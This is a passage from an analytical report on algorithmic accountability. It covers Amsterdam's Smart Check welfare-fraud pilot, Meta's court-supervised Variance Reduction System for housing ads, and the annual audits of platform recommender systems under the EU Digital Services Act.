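Lighthouse also found that the model mostly led to more investigations than before, and that these were justified almost no more often. This was probably partly because the cut-off was too low. The developers had trained the model on data in which half the cases were suspicious. They could easily have raised the cut-off. The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

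The pilot could not show which account was right. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a human also reviewed each application. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison with caseworkers involves different applicants from a different period, and a change in who applied could look like a change in performance.

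The pilot was also small for measuring bias. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone could easily produce that relative gap of about 22%. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the same relative gap would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The problem is much worse for smaller groups. Among 40 migrant mothers, wrongly flagging 15% instead of 10% means a difference of two people.

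Even if the reversal was real, its cause is unclear. The reweighting may have overcorrected, the mix of applicants may have changed, or investigators may have judged cases differently once the results had consequences. Running the original model on the same 1,600 applications would show whether the reweighting was responsible. A longer pilot in which caseworkers independently screened a random share of applications would have helped test the other two explanations.

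Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from handing over applicants' records. Under an unusual arrangement, Lighthouse instead designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and the city shared only the totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The arrangement still let the journalists measure wrongful flags for each group, which they had been unable to do in Rotterdam.

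### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, and he said he would have found it hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

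Some critics thought more testing would not have helped. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. He recommended ending the project because the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person.

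Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, criticised the decision to stop the model because it meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam listed existing safeguards, such as staff training and having a second person check each decision, but included the Smart Check findings only as a note about something that might be added. The model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness* (2025), lists it as out of use but still describes it as treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process.

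Berkers's objection is strong. Abandoning a model removes its errors, but whether people are better off depends on what replaces it. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers' bias and could have tried to reduce it, with or without an algorithm. But De Koning's case for continuing is weaker than it looks, because repairing the model on live applications meant exposing more people to investigations that the city could not yet show were fair.

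Rotterdam replaced its model with random selection, at least until a new one was ready. If the city's figures are right, 1,000 investigations of people chosen at random would find about 210 who had broken a rule, compared with about 315 using the model, so roughly 105 more people who had broken no rule would be investigated. But every recipient has the same chance of being investigated, whatever their age, sex or command of Dutch. The city also learns how often people it had no reason to suspect have made a mistake, which it would need to know to train a better model or test one properly.

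## Meta's housing advertisements: a court-supervised change to ad delivery, 2022–2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to change how its system chose who saw housing ads while that system kept running. Amsterdam, by contrast, dropped its model when the pilot went badly. Amsterdam had also chosen its own measure of fairness, whereas Meta agreed on one with the US Justice Department that a federal court could enforce. Meta met its targets, but tests by outside researchers found that the corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money.

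### How an auction can skew an audience

Suppose an estate agent advertises a flat on Facebook to every adult in a city. Each time Meta has a chance to show one of them an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

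The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

In an invented example, the agent bids 2, the quality score is 0.01, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.06. Meta predicts that one man has a 3% chance of clicking on the ad for the flat. The ad's total value is then 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so he sees it. Meta predicts a 2% chance for one woman, which lowers the total value to 0.05, so she sees the rival ad. If the predictions for other users follow the same pattern, mostly men will see the ad for the flat, although the agent targeted everyone. Competition can have the same effect. If clothes shops bid heavily for women's attention, the ad for the flat may lose those auctions even when women are as likely as men to click on it.

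The agent cannot see any of this, because Meta's software sets all three numbers and Meta does not disclose them. Researchers can detect the skew by buying a pair of ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience, and varying only what the ads offer. If men mostly see one and women mostly see the other, the advertiser's targeting cannot be the reason. Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and others with developing this method in 2019 and using it to find skew by both gender and race. Later studies found skewed delivery of job and education ads that may have broken discrimination law.

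Meta tells advertisers the gender and area of the people who saw an ad, but not their race, so the researchers built their audiences from public voter records, taking only Black voters from some areas and only white voters from others. Meta's breakdown by area then showed which group had seen the ad. The researchers swapped the areas and ran the ads again to check that location was not causing the difference.

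### From targeting to delivery

In 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Communications Workers of America union. Housing Online reported that companies advertising housing, jobs or credit could no longer target people by age, gender or ZIP code. Facebook also removed targeting categories related to race, religion and other protected characteristics. It modified its Lookalike Audience tool, which found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience.

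The settlement limited what advertisers could choose, but Meta's auction still determined who within the chosen audience saw an ad. According to Imana and colleagues, Sapiezynski and others tested the modified tool in 2022 and found that demographic bias persisted.

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 over how it targeted and delivered housing ads, and filed a settlement the same day. This was the federal government's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that would make the people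 who saw a housing ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it.

The two sides had not yet decided how much closer. The settlement would become void if they could not agree on targets by the end of 2022. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Frequent Facebook users have more chances to see any given ad, so the system weights each person by the number of ads they have seen.

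An impression is one display of an ad. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions that the eligible audience received over those 30 days. Suppose the audience consists of 600 women who saw 20 ads each and 400 men who saw 30 each. Each group received 12,000 impressions, so both eligible ratios are 0.5.

The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of one particular ad. If men receive 400 of the first 1,000 impressions and women 600, the delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two kinds of ratio:

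variance = ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1

A variance of 0.1, or 10%, means that 100 of the 1,000 impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression narrows both gaps. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

A small group can lose much of its share of impressions without producing a large variance. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% but receive 5% of the impressions, and the missing 5% goes to white users, the variance is only 5%, even though Black users see the ad half as often as they should.

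To reduce the variance, the VRS multiplies the advertiser's bid. In the example of the flat, multiplying the bid by 1.3 for the woman raises the total value to 2.6 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.062, so she now sees the ad. Multiplying it by 0.8 for the man lowers the total value to 1.6 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.058, so he no longer sees it. Either change narrows the gap, but only the first shows the ad to someone who would not otherwise have seen it.

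A machine-learning module determines whether to raise or lower a bid. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the person and the latest variance measurement, and they do not include the person's race or sex. Meta trained the module on past data to predict which adjustment would reduce the variance.

Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It assigns a person to one group if the estimated probability reaches 50%, so someone with a 55% chance of being white counts as white. The Upstart monitor used similar estimates but counted a person whose race was uncertain partly in each group. Imana and colleagues warn that ignoring uncertainty in the estimates may understate disparities.

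### Targets and results

The compliance metrics set the share of housing ads that had to have a variance of no more than 10%, and the share that had to have a variance of no more than 5%. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) shows that these targets rose in three steps during 2023. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the share required to have a variance for race of no more than 10% went from 72.2% to 76.1% and then 81.0%.

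The consultancy Guidehouse reviewed Meta's compliance every four months. The results below, for May to August 2024, come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its fifth report under that title.

| Variance | Required, ads with 300 or more impressions | Reached | Required, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
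| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta passed all eight tests. Its margins had been smaller in the last four months of 2023, when 82.3% of the larger ads were within 10% for race, according to Guidehouse's third report (2024). Its results therefore kept improving after the targets stopped rising.

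The metrics set no limit on the variance of ads that missed the thresholds. In the summer of 2024, 14.5% of the larger ads had a variance above 10% for race, and each would have counted the same whether its variance was 11% or 40%.

### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it. The Justice Department had to consent to the choice and could have proposed its own candidate. Anyone who had worked on the case for either side was ineligible, and the reviewer had to disclose any other work for either side in the previous five years. If Meta refused to supply information that Guidehouse considered necessary, the dispute could go to the court.

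Like Meta, Upstart paid for its monitor, which still recommended changes that Upstart refused. The larger difference was that Upstart's monitor could search for a better model, while Guidehouse had to verify that Meta had met the agreed targets. Guidehouse had no mandate to assess whether those targets were right.

For each housing ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the number of impressions by group and the variance it had calculated. Guidehouse repeated the calculation and got the same coverage as Meta on every metric. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not the impression totals, because Guidehouse did not have the individual records from which Meta had compiled them.

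Guidehouse partly made up for this by inventing a set of users and ads, having Meta process them, and comparing Meta's results with its own. Guidehouse's first report (2023) used this method to examine the random noise that Meta adds to its counts by race to stop anyone from working out an individual's estimated race. The noise lowered the share of invented ads within 5% from 54.2% to an average of 32.9%.

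The noise made Meta's results look worse in this test, because random errors create apparent gaps where the real ones are small. But the measured variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data. Meta's figure for any single ad may therefore be far from the true value, even if the errors largely average out over many ads.

While examining the results from the invented data, Meta also discovered that the software for sampling eligible audiences was returning too few people. The software should almost always have returned at least 75% of the users requested, but in late 2023 it did so for only 89.8% of samples. Meta replaced it in January 2024. Guidehouse's fourth report (2024) found that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as credit or employment ads. When Guidehouse added them, Meta still met the targets.

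Guidehouse concluded that the small samples had not affected the outcome either. It considered a sample of 385 users large enough because it can estimate a group's share to within five percentage points. This is a loose standard, since that margin of error is as large as the stricter threshold for variance.

As Imana and colleagues point out, Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It therefore could not have found out whether the VRS made housing ads more expensive.

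### Testing the system with paired campaigns

In 2023, AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind OpenSCHUFA, called for audits fully independent of Meta. Imana and colleagues later carried out such an audit as ordinary advertisers, running each ad once with the VRS and once without it.

They could not do this with real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, and declaring an ad turns the system on. So they ran six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and declared one copy of each as housing. They expected the hair ad to reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men.

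Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. Its audience was a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The two copies used different lists so they would not bid against each other. The researchers ran every ad on three pairs of lists, once to measure race and once to measure gender, for 36 pairs in total.

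The VRS reduced variance. For race, variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. For gender, there was little to correct because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios, since only Meta knows them. They used the average delivery of the ads that had the VRS turned on. This method assumes that the system meets its target on average, so it tends to make the system look better than it is. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched a larger share of the white voters than of the Black voters to user accounts, so the matched audience was about 57% white, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 58%.

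The system also made the ads less efficient. On average they reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because every ad had the same $20 budget. The copies used different audiences and may have faced different competition, which could explain some of the difference in individual pairs. The cost increase might also differ for a landlord with a larger budget than these small tests used.

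Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, so Imana and colleagues tried those labels on the hair ad. Without the VRS, between 60% and 65% of the ad's audience was Black. With a housing label, the share fell to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. With an employment or credit label, it was still 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the VRS did much less where Meta had no enforceable target.

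### What the metric leaves out

Imana and colleagues also argue that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a fair chance to see housing ads, because variance is calculated from impressions, including repeat views by the same person. Suppose an ad whose eligible audience is half men and half women appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen it. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

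Coverage has a similar problem. It counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million, so Meta could correct the small ads and leave the largest alone. The researchers estimated the possible effect using about 32,900 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The target for race lets 19% of the larger ads exceed 10%. Leaving out the largest 19% of the political ads would exclude 78.9% of their impressions, compared with 19% if the ads were chosen at random.

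There is no evidence that Meta has used this loophole, and housing ads may differ from political ones. Guidehouse could have checked by calculating what share of impressions, as well as what share of ads, came within the thresholds. It already had the data it needed, which listed impressions and variance for every ad.

The third objection is that the metric permits levelling down, which means making groups equal by giving the better-served group less, with no gain for the other. Suppose the eligible audience is evenly split between women and men, but women receive 600 impressions of an ad and men receive 400. Meta could bring the variance to zero by raising men's impressions to 600 or by cutting women's to 400. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of impressions.

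The hair ad gave some evidence of levelling down in practice. In four of its six pairs, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain as many.

Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn, a technology and justice nonprofit, drew up minimum standards for fair ad delivery with feedback from two of the study's authors. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the VRS does not cover disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. For example, suppose an ad's impressions are split equally between white women and Black men. Half go to women and half to Black people, so if the eligible audience is also evenly split by sex and by race, both variances would be zero even though no Black woman had seen the ad.

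### Splitting the budget

The higher cost of fairer delivery seems to come largely from the way Meta built the VRS, though Meta might answer that fairer delivery has to cost more because it means winning auctions that the ad would otherwise lose. Imana and colleagues compared a single $20 campaign that used the VRS with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Over 36 comparisons, the four campaigns together usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

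Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and even an equal split of impressions might not meet the settlement's targets. In these tests the eligible ratios for race were about 42% and 58%, so a 50/50 split of impressions would have had a variance of 8%, which is within the 10% threshold but not the 5% one. Dividing the budget in proportion to the eligible ratios might solve this, but the researchers did not test it.

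Housing advertisers could not split their budgets this way themselves, because they cannot target by race or sex. Meta could do it for them using the estimates it already makes. But setting budgets openly by race might invite a claim of disparate treatment, and the VRS may have some protection from such a claim because race is kept out of the module's inputs. The researchers offer budget-splitting as evidence that better methods exist, not as a finished replacement.

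### Meta's position

Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, presented the VRS as part of a longer effort to prevent discrimination. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) says the VRS helps an ad's actual audience reflect its eligible audience more closely while protecting users' privacy. Austin acknowledges that approaches to fairness in advertising are still evolving, but says Meta could not wait for a consensus before acting. His updates also cite Guidehouse's findings that Meta had met the standards. The last update, from December 2023, does not address the cost increase that Imana and colleagues later measured.

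The U.S. Department of Justice shares responsibility with Meta for the choice of metric, including leaving reach, cost and the size of ads out of the targets. In *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department said it had concluded that the system would substantially reduce variances. The paired campaigns support that conclusion for race.

### The end of court oversight

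Meta's duties to run the VRS for housing ads and report to a reviewer were due to end with the settlement on 27 June 2026, unless the court approved an extension.

It is not established whether that happened. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The page dates from January 2025, before the sixth report would have been due, so the absence of that report is not evidence that the reviews stopped early. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, updated in November 2025, shows no filings since January 2023. Neither record shows whether Meta kept the system running after June 2026 or whether anyone still reviews it.

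The employment and credit tests suggest that the correction could become much weaker if Meta has kept it running without binding targets. The settlement permanently released Meta from the claims the government had over these allegations in June 2022. The government also promised not to start new proceedings over the allegations, but only for the settlement's term, so it could still bring a case about later conduct. That may be unlikely, because federal agencies have retreated from disparate-impact enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but unless a court ordered Meta to disclose its data, they would have to rely on outside tests like the paired campaigns.

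## Audits of recommender systems under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, covers whole platforms and has no end date, unlike Meta's American settlement, which covered one kind of advertisement for a limited time. The DSA requires the largest platforms to hire outside auditors every year. These audits include recommender systems that had been running for years before anyone had to examine them.

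The audit duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces the rules against them. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### The yearly cycle

Each year a platform must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, children and users' well-being. It must consider how its recommender system's design affects those risks, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

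The platform then chooses and pays a firm to audit its compliance, an arrangement much like Meta's with Guidehouse. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the platform must give the auditor all relevant data. The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty, and recommends changes unless the conclusion is "positive". The platform replies in an audit implementation report, which lists the changes it will make and justifies rejecting any of the recommendations.

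The auditor cannot compel the platform to do anything, and although the Commission can, its procedure is slow. It opens an investigation and may then issue preliminary findings of a suspected breach, which the platform can contest. The case may end in binding commitments by the platform or in a final decision that can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. TikTok did not do this for TikTok Lite Rewards, a scheme that rewarded people for using the app, and it withdrew the scheme from the EU under a binding commitment. The scheme was much easier to give up than TikTok's main feed, on which the whole service depends. The feed was already in use when the law took effect, and by December 2026 the European Commission had issued only preliminary findings about it.

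### What the auditors concluded

Some duties in the DSA are narrow. Under Article 27, a platform must explain in plain language the main parameters of its recommender system, meaning the factors that matter most in choosing what people see. Article 38 requires it to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. By contrast, Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risk but set no limit on how much risk may remain.

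The most complete count of audit opinions is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG itself performs such audits, including TikTok's, so it has an interest in how they are perceived. The shares below are for the 2025 round.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported, and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
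| Explain the feed's main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were toughest on the first duty, which they can check by comparing dates and reading the notices. On systemic risk, they gave few negative conclusions but many comments, and they gave no conclusion for about four services.

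The overall opinions look much harsher because a single negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion negative. A late notice therefore counts as much as a failure to assess a feed's risks. In 2024 auditors gave 16 of the 19 services a negative overall opinion, and in 2025 they gave one to 19 of the 23 whose reports KPMG examined. Of the other four in 2025, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

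KPMG describes the second round of audits as a steady improvement. Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. For recommender systems, between 13% and 25% of conclusions were negative in the first round, depending on the duty, and none were in the second.

Some of the overall improvement may come from how KPMG counted. Its three categories add up to 100% in both years, so they evidently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives a platform 60 positive conclusions and 10 negative ones, 14% are negative. If the next year's auditor reaches no conclusion on those ten duties, the negative share falls to zero without the platform changing anything.

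Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in 2024, but had the highest share of them in 2025. KPMG explains that Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law and KPMG counted each judgement once for every duty in the article, so one negative conclusion could count several times.

No complete count exists yet for 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that some of that year's documents were still unpublished on 1 December. It also reports that the consultancy FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults.

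### Testing documents or testing the feed

A positive conclusion on a recommender system depends on how the auditor interpreted the law. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared the first round of audits and found that platforms had supplied many of the definitions themselves. TikTok defined "main parameters" as "broad categories of signals", while Snap, which runs Snapchat, defined them as the primary factors determining the output. YouTube and X did not define the term.

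The law also says users must be able to change their feed through a "directly and easily accessible" option. Pinterest took this to mean an option that first appears as a pop-up and is one click away. Snap's definition referred to tools available to all users. A setting four menus deep could therefore meet Snap's definition but not Pinterest's. TikTok redacted its definition, so the public cannot know what standard its auditor applied.

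*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, by Holznagel, quotes the contract between Meta and its auditor EY, which said that EY would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". Meta was responsible for interpreting the law and defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts the platform's reading of the law is checking compliance with that reading. One benefit of the arrangement was that it made some of the platforms' private definitions public. Facebook, for example, took "without undue delay" to mean 72 hours when acting on certain complaints.

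The methods also varied. For YouTube, the auditor compared recommendations before and after a user changed the settings. For Pinterest, it examined documentation and code, and for Facebook, a published description of the system and a sample of changes. Chapman considers the YouTube test the most robust. EY audited all three services, so the choice of firm does not explain the differences.

A review of documents can miss problems with a feature such as Facebook's feed without profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook did not keep this feed in place after a user chose it, but Holznagel found no mention of the problem in EY's audit. An auditor could have found it by choosing the option on a phone, closing the app and opening it again.

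*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the auditing profession's methods. The auditors followed a general assurance standard, under which they inspect records, watch procedures, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat selected steps. These methods suit accounting controls, which will probably work tomorrow if they work today. A recommender feed responds to each user and changes constantly, so an accurate description in March may reveal little about what a 15-year-old sees in June.

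Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users by creating accounts with known ages and interests, having them watch and like videos according to a script, and recording what the platform recommends. This is outside testing, and small choices about the accounts or session length can change the result, but it does examine what the feed does.

EY omitted such tests and also stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. EY's reason was that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may introduce bias. Holznagel argues convincingly that such doubts are a reason to test the algorithms.

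### X and its two auditors

Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI instead. The Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023 that covered X's handling of systemic risks, but FTI still assessed whether X met its duties in that area. X's *Independent Audit*, which FTI completed in August 2024, states that its conclusions do not prejudge any EU proceedings.

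FTI gave X a negative conclusion on how it had assessed its risks. X's documents mentioned the required subjects, but FTI saw no evidence that the company had assessed them in a "robust and effective way". For example, X treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy purely as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves some borderline posts up but limits how widely the recommender system spreads them. FTI wanted X to consider the policy a source of risk too, because the posts stay online. It also recommended that X fully assess each recommender system and measure how accurate those systems are when X relies on them to limit the spread of posts.

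FTI's second negative conclusion concerned X's efforts to reduce risk. X judged its safeguards by how much prohibited content users reported after its own systems had missed it, and FTI found no other measure of whether they worked. That number would fall if users stopped reporting. It would also not capture the cumulative harm from many posts that are each permitted.

Chapman notes that FTI lacked the resources to run its planned tests of X's recommender system. FTI based its criticisms mainly on what X could not demonstrate, not on measurements of how X's feed affected users.

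X responded to the audit in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). It had already fixed a confusing route to its contact forms, and it agreed to add a short explanation of its content recommendations to its terms of service. On systemic risk, however, X wrote that it "does not intend to implement the auditor's recommendations". It argued that the Commission's ongoing investigation made the meaning of the law uncertain, and that the auditor's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

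X had a point about questions of interpretation, such as whether a particular policy counts as a systemic risk. But measuring whether its safeguards worked would give a company useful information whatever the Commission decided. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, calls the uncertainty a weak excuse for disregarding FTI's findings altogether.

X then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, which covers August 2024 to June 2025, gives no conclusion on ten duties that the Commission was investigating, including those to assess and reduce systemic risk. BDO reached no negative conclusions on the other duties, but it gave X a negative overall opinion because it had not reached a conclusion on those ten. It said the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Readers comparing the two audits cannot tell whether X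 fixed the problems FTI had found.

Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Albert argues that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold judgement, as an industry group to which BDO belonged had recommended. The timing fits his account but does not prove the motive. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require auditor changes to stop firms from becoming too close to their clients.

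### Why auditors give no opinion

The group is the European Contact Group, whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In its guidance, it advises auditors in many cases to issue a disclaimer of opinion, meaning that they give no conclusion, on a duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

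The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. BDO wrote that it lacked documents explaining the reasons or criteria for the proceedings against X, so it could not identify every risk or design suitable tests. Albert suspects that audit firms also fear legal trouble if they approve something the Commission later condemns.

Holznagel's legal objection is that Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. He rejects three possible defences for omitting these duties. The law allows a platform to redact sensitive findings from the published report, but the auditor must still do the assessment. A platform's refusal to cooperate might excuse a gap, but EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully. The right against self-incrimination is narrow for companies, and the auditors had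 not relied on it.

Albert's case is persuasive, partly because auditors never have all the evidence, so their reason would excuse them from almost any difficult judgement. An auditor can describe what it examined, draw a conclusion from it and warn that the Commission may know more, which is close to what FTI did. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice by the time the second round of reports came out.

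Disclaimers also help a platform delay action. X cited the Commission's investigation as its reason for not acting, and BDO gave the same reason for not checking. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case, it had still not decided the part about systemic risk.

The fine was imposed in the first final decision under the DSA, for breaches of transparency duties. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan* reports that X agreed to improve its public archive of advertisements and give researchers better access to public data. An independent auditor will check those changes. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records what appears to be a court challenge to the decision, on the ground that the Commission was wrong to treat Elon Musk and several of his companies as a single economic unit.

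### TikTok's feed

Neither TikTok nor Meta had a final decision against it on the risks described below.

| Service | Auditor's conclusion on assessing and reducing systemic risk | Commission's position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | None in 2024 (KPMG) | Preliminary findings in February and November 2026 |
| Facebook | None in 2024 (EY) | Preliminary findings in December 2026 |
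| Instagram | None in 2024 (EY) | Preliminary findings in December 2026 |

KPMG did judge TikTok on the narrower duties. No service received a negative conclusion on its recommender disclosures in 2025, so TikTok's explanation of its feed passed, at worst with comments. But a platform can accurately tell people that it recommends more of what they watch even if it has never considered whether this harms them.

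In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* argued that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

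Auditors could have examined the same features. KPMG reports that in 2025 one auditor issued a negative conclusion about an unnamed platform's infinite scroll and time-limited offers, under the DSA's separate ban on manipulative design.

The November findings concerned "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos on one theme receives more and more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* lists sadness, isolation and body image among the themes that can do harm when repeated. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes these findings too, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), which cites the news site The Record.

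*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company acknowledges that repeated viewing of permitted videos may harm well-being. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on such themes. It rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But these ratings cover a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and extended use of the app, so nobody can tell how TikTok rated rabbit holes in particular.

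Isola's best criticism is that TikTok based the lower rating partly on evidence that did not test the safeguard, dispersion. TikTok counted the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. The number of removals does not show whether a user who watched one permitted video about dieting then received twenty more.

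An auditor could measure this directly by creating 200 accounts, having half of them linger on dieting videos, and counting the dieting videos among the next 300 that each account receives. Anyone can run that test from outside TikTok. An auditor with inside access could also ask TikTok to turn off dispersion for half of the accounts, to measure how much the safeguard changes the count. If KPMG had arranged such a test in 2024, TikTok and the Commission could have had the results two years before the preliminary findings.

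### Meta and scam advertisements

In 2024, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those to assess and reduce systemic risk. In 2025, the auditor gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because there were so many investigations into them.

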